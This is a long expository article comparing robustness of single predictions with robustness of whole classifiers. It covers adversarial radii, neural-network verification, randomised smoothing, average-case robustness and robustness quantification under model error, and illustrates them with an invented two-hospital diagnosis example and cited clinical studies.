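# Robustness of a Single Prediction and Robustness of a Whole Classifier: Adversarial Robustness, Distribution Shift and Robust Optimisation Compared

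## What does it mean to call a classifier, or one of its predictions, robust?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a patient to "ill" or "healthy". Researchers call a classifier robust, roughly, when it still performs well after something has changed. They also call a single prediction, such as a diagnosis, robust when it would have been the same had something been slightly different.

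These two uses matter to different people. A patient with a new diagnosis wants to know whether it would stand. The managers of a hospital that runs the program on thousands of patients want its error rate to stay where it was when they bought it. A low error rate does not answer the patient's question. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) point out in *Robustness quantification* that even if a classifier is right 99% of the time, the user still wants to know whether the present case belongs to the other 1%.

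Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, show how far the two questions can separate in real data. They took the records of 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Ultrasound had confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them. From the same six facts about each patient they built five models, and three of these ranked the patients equally well: in each, a randomly chosen patient with a clot had an 84% chance of a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen patient without one. The team then applied a cut-off of 2% risk, set low because a missed clot can kill. For one patient the three models gave 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. So the choice between three models that rank equally well decided whether this patient counted as a suspected case. (The models were equal in ranking only.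 At the 2% cut-off one of them caught 98% of the clots and another 82%, which a hospital would certainly notice.)

### Vocabulary, and two hospitals

An instance is one case to classify, here one patient. Its features are the recorded facts the classifier uses, such as age or a blood result. Its true class is what the patient really has, which is usually unknown when the prediction is made. Many classifiers first compute class probabilities, the probability of each class given the features, and then output the most probable class.

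A classifier learns from a training set of past instances with known classes. Theorists treat this set as a sample from a training distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of features and class in the population that supplied the data. Developers then measure the classifier's accuracy, the fraction of its predictions that are correct, on a test set of other instances with known classes that were not used in training. Even an ideal classifier rarely reaches 100% accuracy, because two patients with identical features can have different conditions. Distribution shift, a change in the population between training and use, can occur when a hospital installs a program trained on another hospital's records.

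The following sections illustrate these ideas with an invented example. Two hospitals, A and B, use the same program. Every patient has a score x. Ill patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean +1, and healthy patients' scores follow one with mean −1. The standard deviation is 1 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, so the two groups overlap much more at A. Each hospital has half of all the patients, and half of its patients are ill. The program also receives the name of the hospital as a feature. It outputs "ill" when x is positive and "healthy" otherwise.

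At A, the program misses an ill patient only when her score falls more than one standard deviation below the mean for ill patients. Because the scores are normally distributed, this happens with probability 0.159. The program misclassifies healthy patients at the same rate, so its accuracy at A is 0.841. At B, the cut-off lies two standard deviations from each mean, so the accuracy is 0.977. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, 0.909. Per thousand patients, the program makes about 159 errors at A, 23 at B and 91 across both.

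The cut-off at zero is also the best available. Dividing the height of the ill patients' bell curve at score x by the height of the healthy patients' curve gives the odds of illness, which are e^(2x) at A and e^(8x) at B. Both exceed 1 exactly when x is positive, so the more probable class at a given score is the same at both hospitals. The classifier therefore predicts "ill" for a patient with x = 0.5 at either hospital, though the probability of illness is 0.73 at A and 0.98 at B.

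### The four parts of a robustness claim

Is this program robust? The question has no answer yet, and Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, explain why. In their analysis robustness is a relation, and a complete claim has four parts. The target is the thing that must stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes that the claim covers. The tolerance is how much the target may move before the claim fails. They write the condition as follows:

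for all m in D_M: d_T(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α_T

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D_M the domain and α_T the tolerance, while d_T measures how far the target has moved. The notation do(M) = m comes from research on causality and means setting the modifier to m, rather than observing that value in the data.

Because the claim must hold for all values in the domain, one value that moves the target too far defeats it, however improbable that value is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to separate robustness from uncertainty quantification, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is and weighs scenarios by their likelihood. A large tolerance makes the claim easy to satisfy. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less tolerance for a program that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

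The condition requires the score to be stable but does not require the predictions to be correct. A program that answered "healthy" for every patient would pass even if no change in the score were allowed, yet it would be wrong half the time in the two hospitals. Freiesleben and Grote accept this consequence and hold that an analysis of robustness is meaningful only if the model already performs well under ordinary conditions.

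*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) builds on this scheme to discuss the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, and shortens it to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In that paper, the target, or the first "what", is always the system's performance. Freiesleben and Grote allow other targets, including single predictions and the explanations that accompany predictions. Their broader scheme is needed here because the patient's question is about a single prediction.

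For the patient with x = 0.5, the target is her predicted class. The distance d_T is 0 if the class stays the same and 1 if it changes, and the tolerance is 0. The modifier is her score, and the domain is every score within 0.3 of the recorded one. The lowest of these is 0.2, which is still positive, so the prediction is robust. If the domain is instead every score within 0.6, it includes −0.1, where the class changes, so the prediction is not robust. Holding her score fixed and altering the probabilities that the program has learned would test a different claim about the same diagnosis.

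Stability of this kind is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers varied the weight of diagnostic markers to check that the output depended on clinically meaningful information. If the prediction had stayed the same under every such change, that would have suggested it did not.

For the hospital's question, the target is accuracy, which is 0.909 overall. Let the modifier be the mix of patients, the domain a share from hospital A of between 40% and 60%, and the tolerance two percentage points. Accuracy is 0.923 when 40% of patients come from A and 0.896 when 60% do. Both are within about 1.4 points of the starting value, so the robustness claim holds. If the domain also includes the case where every patient comes from A, accuracy can fall to 0.841 and the claim fails. Freiesleben and Grote regard performance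 in use as the most important target in current research. One of their examples is a program that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because staff had taken them in poor light.

The target can also sit one step further back, in the procedure that produces classifiers. The modifier is then the training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) contains a definition with exactly this form, under the name uniform stability:

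Δ_sup = sup over S, S′ and z of |loss(Alg(S), z) − loss(Alg(S′), z)|

Alg(S) is the classifier that the procedure produces from training set S. The sets S and S′ differ in exactly one example, z is any labelled case, and the loss penalises bad predictions. Δ_sup is the smallest tolerance for which the claim is true, rather than one chosen in advance. It puts an upper limit on the expected gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same population.

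Δ_sup depends heavily on the choice of loss, though. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, Δ_sup can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 whenever swapping one training example can flip one prediction anywhere. Δ_sup is informative only if the loss changes gradually. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses the word "robustness" itself for a property of learning procedures, namely that a test case similar to a training case has a similar error.

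Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, replace the whole training set, rather than one example, with a fresh sample of the same size. They examine stability at four levels: the average estimated risk, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups and the risk of each individual. In a simulation, they trained 1,000 models, each on its own sample of 100 people, and applied them all to the same 100,000 other people, whose true average risk was 0.5. For 95% of the models, the average estimate was between about 0.42 and 0.58. For one randomly selected person, whose true risk was also about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With training samples of 5,000, the range for the average narrowed to between 0.49 and 0.51, but estimates for an individual with a true risk of 0.5 could still be about 0.1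 too high or too low.

So even for a training procedure, one has to specify whether robustness concerns a population figure or one person's risk. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes a measure for one person's risk, the classification instability index. It estimates the probability that a retrained model would put the same person on the other side of a treatment threshold, such as the 10% cardiovascular risk at which a general practitioner might consider a statin.

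### Where Detavernier and De Bock draw the line

Adrián Detavernier and Jasper De Bock, of Ghent University, study the robustness of single predictions and call their approach robustness quantification. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), they define the robustness of a prediction as the extent to which one can perturb the classifier's learned probability distribution without changing that prediction.

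In their first 2025 paper, Detavernier and De Bock give the "instance-based character" of their notion of robustness as its main difference from better-known work under the same name. On their account, adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift both describe the overall performance of a classifier. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. Later that year, *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) added robust optimisation to this whole-classifier group. Robust optimisation means choosing the decision whose worst outcome, over a set of possibilities, is best.

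In the version of the list in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) concede that adversarial robustness is "sometimes instance-based", but it perturbs continuous features, whereas their own method perturbs the model.

They were right to concede it, since ten years earlier *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) had defined "pointwise robustness" as the smallest change to one particular input that can change the network's label for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the guide that Detavernier and De Bock cite for adversarial robustness, gives two common definitions. The first is the average, over the population, of the worst loss that an allowed change to each input can cause. The second is the average size of the smallest change that makes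 each input an adversarial example. Both definitions produce one figure for the whole classifier by averaging a quantity defined for a single input.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the concession means that a pointwise adversarial measure and robustness quantification differ in their modifier, since both can have the same target, such as one patient's predicted class. The adversarial measure considers changes to her features, while robustness quantification considers changes to the learned distribution. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, mention both contrasts, but the contrast in modifier is more reliable because it still holds when the adversarial measure concerns a single input. The original distinction applies better to work on distribution shift and robust optimisation, where the target is usually performance over a population.

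Researchers also disagree about what robustness is good for. Freiesleben and Grote think it is most useful for evaluating a model overall, and that uncertainty quantification may matter more for individual predictions. For example, a doctor can defer to the program when its reported uncertainty is low and discount it when it is high. Detavernier and De Bock also want to use robustness for individual predictions. They argue that estimating all the uncertainty in a prediction requires knowing how far the learned distribution is from the true one, which nobody can know under distribution shift without labelled data from the place of use. They avoid this problem by asking how large the error in the learned distribution could be before the prediction changes.

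Freiesleben and Grote use much the same reasoning when they prefer robustness for whole models, because the information needed to assign probabilities to future deployment populations is often missing. This reasoning seems to apply equally to a single patient in a hospital that the training data never covered, which makes it hard to reserve robustness for whole models. On benchmark datasets, Detavernier and De Bock found no clear winner between robustness and uncertainty as a guide to which predictions to trust, and a combination of the two was best or a close second in most cases.

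## How much can an input change before one prediction changes?

The prediction for the patient with x = 0.5 was robust to changes of up to 0.3 but not to changes of up to 0.6. The limit is 0.5, which is more useful to know than either of those results because it does not depend on an allowance chosen in advance.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition for a fixed allowance ε. A classifier N is locally robust at an input x if

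N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where N(x) is the predicted class and the double bars measure distance. The inputs x′ that satisfy the condition form the ε-ball around x. The robustness radius, or critical ε, is the largest r such that every change shorter than r leaves the prediction as it was. A change of exactly r may already flip it.

The radius depends on the choice of distance. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, however many others change. In images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows 8 steps in every pixel at once,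 which in a 224 by 224 colour image is an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

### The exact radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x + b, and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is not. A change δ in the input adds w·δ to the sum. Hölder's inequality limits how much that can be:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The quantity ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm of w. For ℓ2 changes it is the ordinary length of w, and for ℓ∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute weights. For every w some δ reaches the limit exactly, so the radius is

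r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ2 change moves the input straight toward the decision boundary. The worst ℓ∞ change moves every feature by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction brings the weighted sum closer to zero.

The hospital program has a single score, with w = 1 and b = 0, so all distance measures give the same radius, |x|. Changing the hospital's name never changes the prediction. A patient at A with x = 1.0 has a radius of 1.0, and a patient at B with x = 0.5 has a radius of 0.5. The patient at B has the smaller radius but the higher probability of illness, 0.98 compared with 0.88 for the patient at A.

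With more features, the choice of distance matters. Suppose a laboratory computes x by adding 100 measurements, each multiplied by 0.1. The weight vector w then has length 1, and its weights sum to 10. For the patient at A, the ℓ2 radius is still 1.0, but the ℓ∞ radius is only 0.1, so her diagnosis can change if every measurement is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction.

### Bounding the radius of a neural network

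A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step, usually replacing every negative value with zero. No short formula gives its radius, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds.

Adversarial attacks give upper bounds on the radius. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, pose the optimisation problem of finding the shortest change that gives the input a different predicted class. An attack is an algorithm that tries to solve this problem. DeepFool, a well-known attack, reuses the linear formula by replacing the network with the linear function that matches its value and slope at the current input. It moves the input to where that function places the boundary, and repeats both steps until the class changes. When an attack succeeds, the radius can be no larger than the change it found. A failed attack gives no lower bound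 on the radius, and Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

A lower bound needs an argument that covers every input in the ball. The argument usually concerns the margin, the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every rival, the prediction is robust. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains that finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, so the running time of any known method that works for all networks can grow very rapidly with network size. The paper also describes interval bound propagation, a fast substitute that passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single value.

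The hospital program illustrates how the substitute loses precision. Its rule is equivalent to a small network with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, x), that predicts "ill" when h₁ − h₂ is positive. Take the patient with x = 1.0 and allow changes of up to 0.5. Her score then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, h₁ between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁ gives −0.5, so the method cannot certify the prediction. But no single score produces both values, and the true smallest margin is 0.5. For a general ε the method's bound is 1 − 3ε, which is positive only when ε is below 1/3. The method therefore gives 1/3 as a lower bound on her radius, which is actually 1.

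Linear bounds are tighter because the method carries a linear function of the input through the network, and this function never exceeds the quantity of interest. At the output, the function is A·x + c, which lies below the margin. The dual norm gives its minimum over the ball, A·x + c − ε‖A‖_q. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this form. For the patient, both hidden units stay positive as long as ε is below 1, so the margin is exactly 2x − x = x. The bound is 1 − ε, and the method recovers her full radius. In larger networks, some units switch between zero and a positive value inside the ball, and for those units the linear function is only an approximation.

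A complete verifier removes the approximation by splitting the problem into cases. For every unit that can switch, it considers one case in which the unit is at zero and one in which it is positive. Within each combination of cases, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to find. With k such units there are up to 2^k combinations, although branch-and-bound methods skip those that a quickly computed bound can settle. Given enough time, the verifier either proves the prediction robust or produces an adversarial example. It sometimes runs out of time, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) records "timeout" and "unknown" alongside "robust" and "non-robust".

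One verifier run shows whether a prediction is robust for one value of ε. Since a prediction that is robust for some ε is robust for every smaller one, a binary search can narrow down the radius. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses such a search to pick test problems of suitable difficulty. It starts with a lower limit of 0/255 and an upper limit of 16/255 and runs the verifier at the midpoint, 8/255. If the verifier proves robustness, 8/255 becomes the new lower limit, and if it finds a counterexample, the new upper limit. Four runs leave an interval 1/255 wide with a proven lower end, and the radius lies in this interval provided that the prediction fails at 16/255.

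In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that complete verification of some networks for classifying small photographs and traffic signs required so much computation that it limited the precision of their results. *SoK* (2020), a survey, had reported that complete verification could handle networks of up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers without special training. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify similar images together, which cut the average time to analyse a set of images from 13 hours to 5.

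Proofs also become harder as the permitted change grows. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. For one network of 512 neurons, the method proved robustness to three-pixel changes for all 90 images tested. For six-pixel changes, it succeeded on 29 of 46 images, after the researchers excluded those with a known successful attack. Even a finished proof depends on the verifier's arithmetic. According to *SoK*, researchers found that rounding decimal numbers made some complete verifiers unsound, and that an attacker could exploit this.

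### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid any reasoning about the inside of the network. They replace the classifier f by a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to predict after random noise has altered the input. The noise adds to each feature an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns the most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then the prediction of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

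R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes considers the worst possible f. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f assigns a share p_A of the original cloud to the top class. Among all classifiers with that share, the one whose share falls most when the cloud shifts has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The top class therefore keeps its majority under f for every δ shorter than that.

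For the patient with x = 1.0 and noise with σ = 1, the noisy score is positive with probability Φ(1) = 0.841. The certified radius is therefore 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1.0, the same as her exact radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two radii are always equal for linear classifiers.

For a neural network, one has to estimate p_A from samples. The team typically drew 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit for p_A, so that each certificate had at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. If the network classified 84,134 of the patient's 100,000 copies as "ill", the limit would be about 0.838 and the certified radius about 0.985. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way. Each certificate for a photograph from the ImageNet collection took 110 seconds.

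The guarantee covers g, not the original network f. The prediction of f may change well inside the certified radius, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to make its diagnoses with g. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also notes that the usual Gaussian noise certifies only ℓ2 balls. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d, where d is the number of features. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, about a third of one step in pixel value.

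### A stable prediction can be wrong

None of these methods checks whether the prediction is correct. For a healthy patient at A with a score of 2.5, the program predicts "ill" with a radius of 2.5, far larger than the radius for the ill patient with x = 1.0. At A, 42% of the program's wrong predictions have a radius above 0.5, compared with 82% of its correct ones. A large radius here is therefore only weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

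Researchers disagree on whether the definition of an adversarial example should refer to correctness. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the term, which differ in what the prediction for the altered input is compared with. In the table, h is the classifier, c(x) is the true class of x, and x′ is the altered input. The table gives the distance from a patient's score to the nearest adversarial example under each meaning, if the score fully determined who is ill and the true cut-off were 0.2 while the program still used 0.

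| Definition | x′ counts if | x = 0.5 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5, true cut-off 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0.3 | 0 | infinite |

The patient with x = 0.1 is healthy, but the program predicts "ill", so two of the definitions count her unaltered score as an adversarial example. If the score of the patient with x = 0.5 dropped to 0.2, she would be healthy but the program would still predict "ill", so the change would cause an error without changing the prediction. In the last column the program is always right, so no alteration can produce an error, but under the other two definitions it still looks fragile near its cut-off.

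According to Diochnos and colleagues, all three definitions coincide if the original prediction is correct and small changes never alter the true class. Both conditions plausibly hold when a correctly classified photograph is changed too faintly for people to see. In a hospital, the second condition depends on why the score changed. A laboratory error doesn't affect the patient's health, but if her blood has really changed, her health may have changed too.

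Under these definitions, changing a prediction can take many more alterations than reaching an error. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on a list is present, for inputs in which each feature is present or absent at random. If the learned list has k features, changing the prediction takes k/2 + 2^(−k) alterations on average. Unless the learned and true lists are identical, reaching an error takes at most one more alteration than the number of features on the shorter list. With 20 features on the learned list and two on the true list, the averages are about 10 and at most 3, so counting prediction changes would make this rule look much safer than it is.

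They recommend the error-region definition for this reason. However, both it and the corrupted-instance definition require the true class, so nobody can apply either one directly to a patient who has just received a diagnosis. A radius that one can compute at the moment of prediction concerns whether the prediction changes.

### The worst change and a likely one

The radius does not measure how likely a flip is. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose calculating that probability. For each input, they model the errors that could naturally occur, draw many altered copies from that model, and calculate the share whose predicted class differs from the original prediction. They count a flip whether or not the original prediction was correct. One of their examples is an insurer that has turned down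 an applicant and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

If the features of a linear classifier have independent Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation σ, the probability that the prediction flips is Φ(−r/σ), where r is the ℓ2 radius. If laboratory errors in the score have a standard deviation of 0.5 at both hospitals, the patient at A with radius 1.0 has a 2.3% chance of a changed diagnosis and the patient at B with radius 0.5 has a 16% chance. If B's laboratory is more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, her chance drops to 0.6%, which is lower than the chance for the patient at A even though her radius is half as large.

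Even under identical noise, two inputs with the same radius can have different probabilities of a changed prediction if the boundary is not straight. Scher and Trügler use a rule that requires two measurements to exceed their thresholds. If each measurement has an error with standard deviation 1, someone who exceeds both thresholds by 1 has a radius of 1 and a 29% chance of the prediction changing, because either measurement can fall short. Someone who exceeds one threshold by 1 and the other by a wide margin has the same radius but only a 16% chance.

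The two measures also ranked cases differently in their experiments on flower measurements and radar signals. They then tested a small network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather data included ten alternative reconstructions of each hour, which gave a realistic error model for each prediction. Most predictions hardly depended on the exact input values, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. Distances to the nearest adversarial example could not have shown this. However, the result depends on how accurate the error model is, and few applications have ten versions of the data.

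Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) observe in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that when sampling is used to estimate how often a prediction flips, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic in expecting their sampling method to fail for inputs with many features because it would have to explore too large a space. A credible error model does become harder to write down when there are many features, and very rare flips need far more samples however many features there are.

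Running a large network ten thousand times for each input is slow, so Han and colleagues look for a faster way to estimate average-case robustness, the probability that the predicted class stays the same under random noise. They compare two images that both have an adversarial example nearby. A yes-or-no test of adversarial robustness gives the same result for both, even though 99% of the neighbouring inputs keep the correct class around one image and only 1% do around the other.

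Their shortcut builds on the formula for a linear classifier. With two classes, the probability that the prediction stays the same is Φ(r/σ). With more classes, adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some noisy inputs twice, so the formula uses a multidimensional normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. For a neural network, the "Taylor" estimator applies this formula to the linear function that matches the network at the input. The "MMSE" estimator first averages the network over a few noisy copies of the input, so the linear approximation holds over a wider area. For 50 small photographs on an ordinary processor, plain sampling took 1 hour 41 minutes, the Taylor estimator 8 seconds and the MMSE estimator 41 seconds. (The paper's text reports speedups of 35 and 17 times, much less than these running times imply.) Both estimators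 become less accurate as the noise grows, because the linear approximation then fits the network less well.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the network's own class probabilities could identify vulnerable images. They trained a small second network to tell images with high average-case robustness from images with low, and it was right 92% of the time. A network trained the same way to tell images with high class probabilities from images with low was right 58% of the time. They conclude that average-case robustness identifies vulnerable images better. The comparison seems to support the narrower claim that average-case robustness is related to visible features of an image. Images with low average-case robustness tended to show an object close in colour to its background.

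### Why a random change has to be so much longer

Neural networks tolerate a great deal of random noise and very little adversarial change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reported a large gap between the two on real data, and for a linear classifier one can derive its size. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and move the input a distance t along it. The weighted sum changes by t(w·v), so the prediction flips when

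|t| = |w·x + b| / |w·v| = r / |cos θ|

where r is the ℓ2 radius and θ is the angle between v and w. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between v and the d axes add up to 1. A random direction favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and the same holds for the angle between v and w. A typical |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, and the typical distance to a flip is about r√d.

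The distance needed to change the prediction varies widely across random directions. When d is large, nine in ten random directions need between 0.5 and 16 times r√d, assuming the input can move either way along the line. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary, and moving only forward along them never changes a linear classifier's prediction.

In the example with 100 laboratory measurements, the worst change for the patient at A has length 1.0, which is an error of 0.1 in every measurement, with all the errors pointing the same way. A change in a random direction needs a length of about 10 to alter her diagnosis. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each measurement largely cancel out, so the score also has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Her diagnosis would change only if the score were off by ten standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

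Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a more general result in *Robustness of classifiers*, for an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear classifier, the change needs a length of about r√(d/m) to alter the prediction, where d is the input dimension and r is the length of the smallest change that works when any direction is allowed. The constants in this estimate are close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. In tests on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10.

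For large photographs, √d is about 400. Random noise strong enough to make one network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke was plainly visible. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the worst-case length, which people may still not notice.

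## How much model error can one prediction withstand?

A hospital can record a patient's features perfectly and still give her a doubtful diagnosis, because the program learned its probabilities from a limited number of past patients, perhaps in another region. Robustness quantification keeps her features fixed and varies those probabilities. It takes a neighbourhood of similar distributions around the learned one and enlarges it until at least one of them predicts a different class for her. The size of the neighbourhood at that point is the robustness value of her prediction.

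Most versions of the method need a generative classifier, which estimates the joint probability p(c, f) of every combination of a class c and features f. For a patient with features f, it predicts the class with the largest p(c, f). Many popular classifiers are discriminative, which means they estimate how probable each class is for given features, but not how common those features are.

### From credal classification to a robustness value

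The idea comes from imprecise probability, a branch of statistics that works with sets of distributions instead of a single one. A credal classifier takes such a set and outputs every class that is most probable under at least one of its distributions, so a patient may get one class or several. Detavernier and De Bock credit Corani and Zaffalon with observing in 2008 that ordinary classifiers tend to do worse on cases where a credal classifier outputs several classes.

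Somebody has to choose how large the set is, though. A tiny set gives nearly every patient a single class, while a set of all distributions gives every patient every class. In a December 2025 seminar, De Bock called the arbitrariness of this choice the problem with imprecise probabilities. Robustness quantification avoids the choice by reporting how large the set can grow before the prediction is no longer a single class.

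*Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014) introduced the "critical perturbation threshold", which measures how much all of a model's probabilities can change at once before its prediction can change. Its example has two yes-or-no variables, X₁ and X₂. The model gives X₁ a probability of 0.45. It gives X₂ a probability of 0.2 if X₁ is true and 0.9 if X₁ is false. The most probable combination is "X₁ false, X₂ true", at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, and the runner-up is "X₁ true, X₂ false", at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Changing any one or two of the three numbers by 0.06 does not alter this order. Changing all three by 0.06 in the worst directions reverses it, to 0.412 against 0.439, so an analyst who varied one number at a time would overestimate the prediction's robustness. The threshold is 0.05, where both combinations have probability 0.5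 × 0.85 = 0.425.

A prediction is robust exactly when, across all distributions in the neighbourhood, the largest ratio of any rival class's probability to the predicted class's probability is below 1. Finding this maximum does not require listing the distributions. In many models it splits into small separate problems, and a binary search over the neighbourhood's size then finds the threshold at which the prediction stops being robust.

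De Bock and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on 18 public datasets and found that predictions with higher thresholds were more often correct. In a second test, a model labelled 23 facial muscle movements in photographs of posed expressions. The median threshold fell steadily as the number of wrong labels rose from zero to four.

### Three measures of model error

A prediction's robustness value depends on which distributions count as similar to the learned distribution p. The simplest choice is ε-contamination of the whole joint distribution, which replaces p by (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution. Here ε is a share of probability, not an input distance as in the previous section.

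Let p₁ and p₂ be the joint probabilities of the patient's features with the most probable and the second most probable class, and let Δ = p₁ − p₂. The most damaging q puts all its probability on one kind of patient, who has exactly her features and belongs to the rival class. After contamination, the predicted class has probability (1 − ε)p₁ and the rival has (1 − ε)p₂ + ε. The two are equal when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, which gives

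ε_glob = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Detavernier and De Bock prove this formula in their first 2025 paper and call the result the global robustness metric. It still concerns a single prediction; "global" refers to contaminating the joint distribution as a whole. If p₁ is 0.06 and p₂ is 0.02, the value is 0.04/1.04 = 0.038, so the prediction holds until 3.8% of the population has been replaced by people who have exactly the same features as this patient but belong to the other class.

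Patients with rare features get low values on this measure. The gap Δ equals the probability of the features multiplied by the difference between the two class probabilities, so it is always smaller than the probability of meeting such a patient. With p₁ = 0.006 and p₂ = 0.0002, it is only about 0.006, even though the predicted class is 30 times as probable as the other class, compared with three times in the first case. For continuous features the value is typically zero, as Lassance and De Bock point out, because any exact set of measurements has probability zero. Every patient in the two hospitals would therefore get zero. If the laboratory rounded scores to one decimal, the patient at A with x = 1.0 would get 0.0085 and the patient at B with x = 0.5 would get 0.0117. With two decimals, both values would be about a tenth as large, although the patients would be the same.

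A second approach contaminates the parts from which the model is built. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class, so that

p(c, f) = p(c) × p(f₁|c) × … × p(f_N|c)

Detavernier and De Bock contaminate each factor separately with the same ε. In the worst case, every factor of the predicted class shrinks to 1 − ε times its old value, and every factor of the rival shrinks in the same way but gains ε. Dividing both sides by the common powers of 1 − ε leaves a tie when

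(p(c) + t) × (p(f₁|c) + t) × … × (p(f_N|c) + t) = p₁, where t = ε/(1 − ε)

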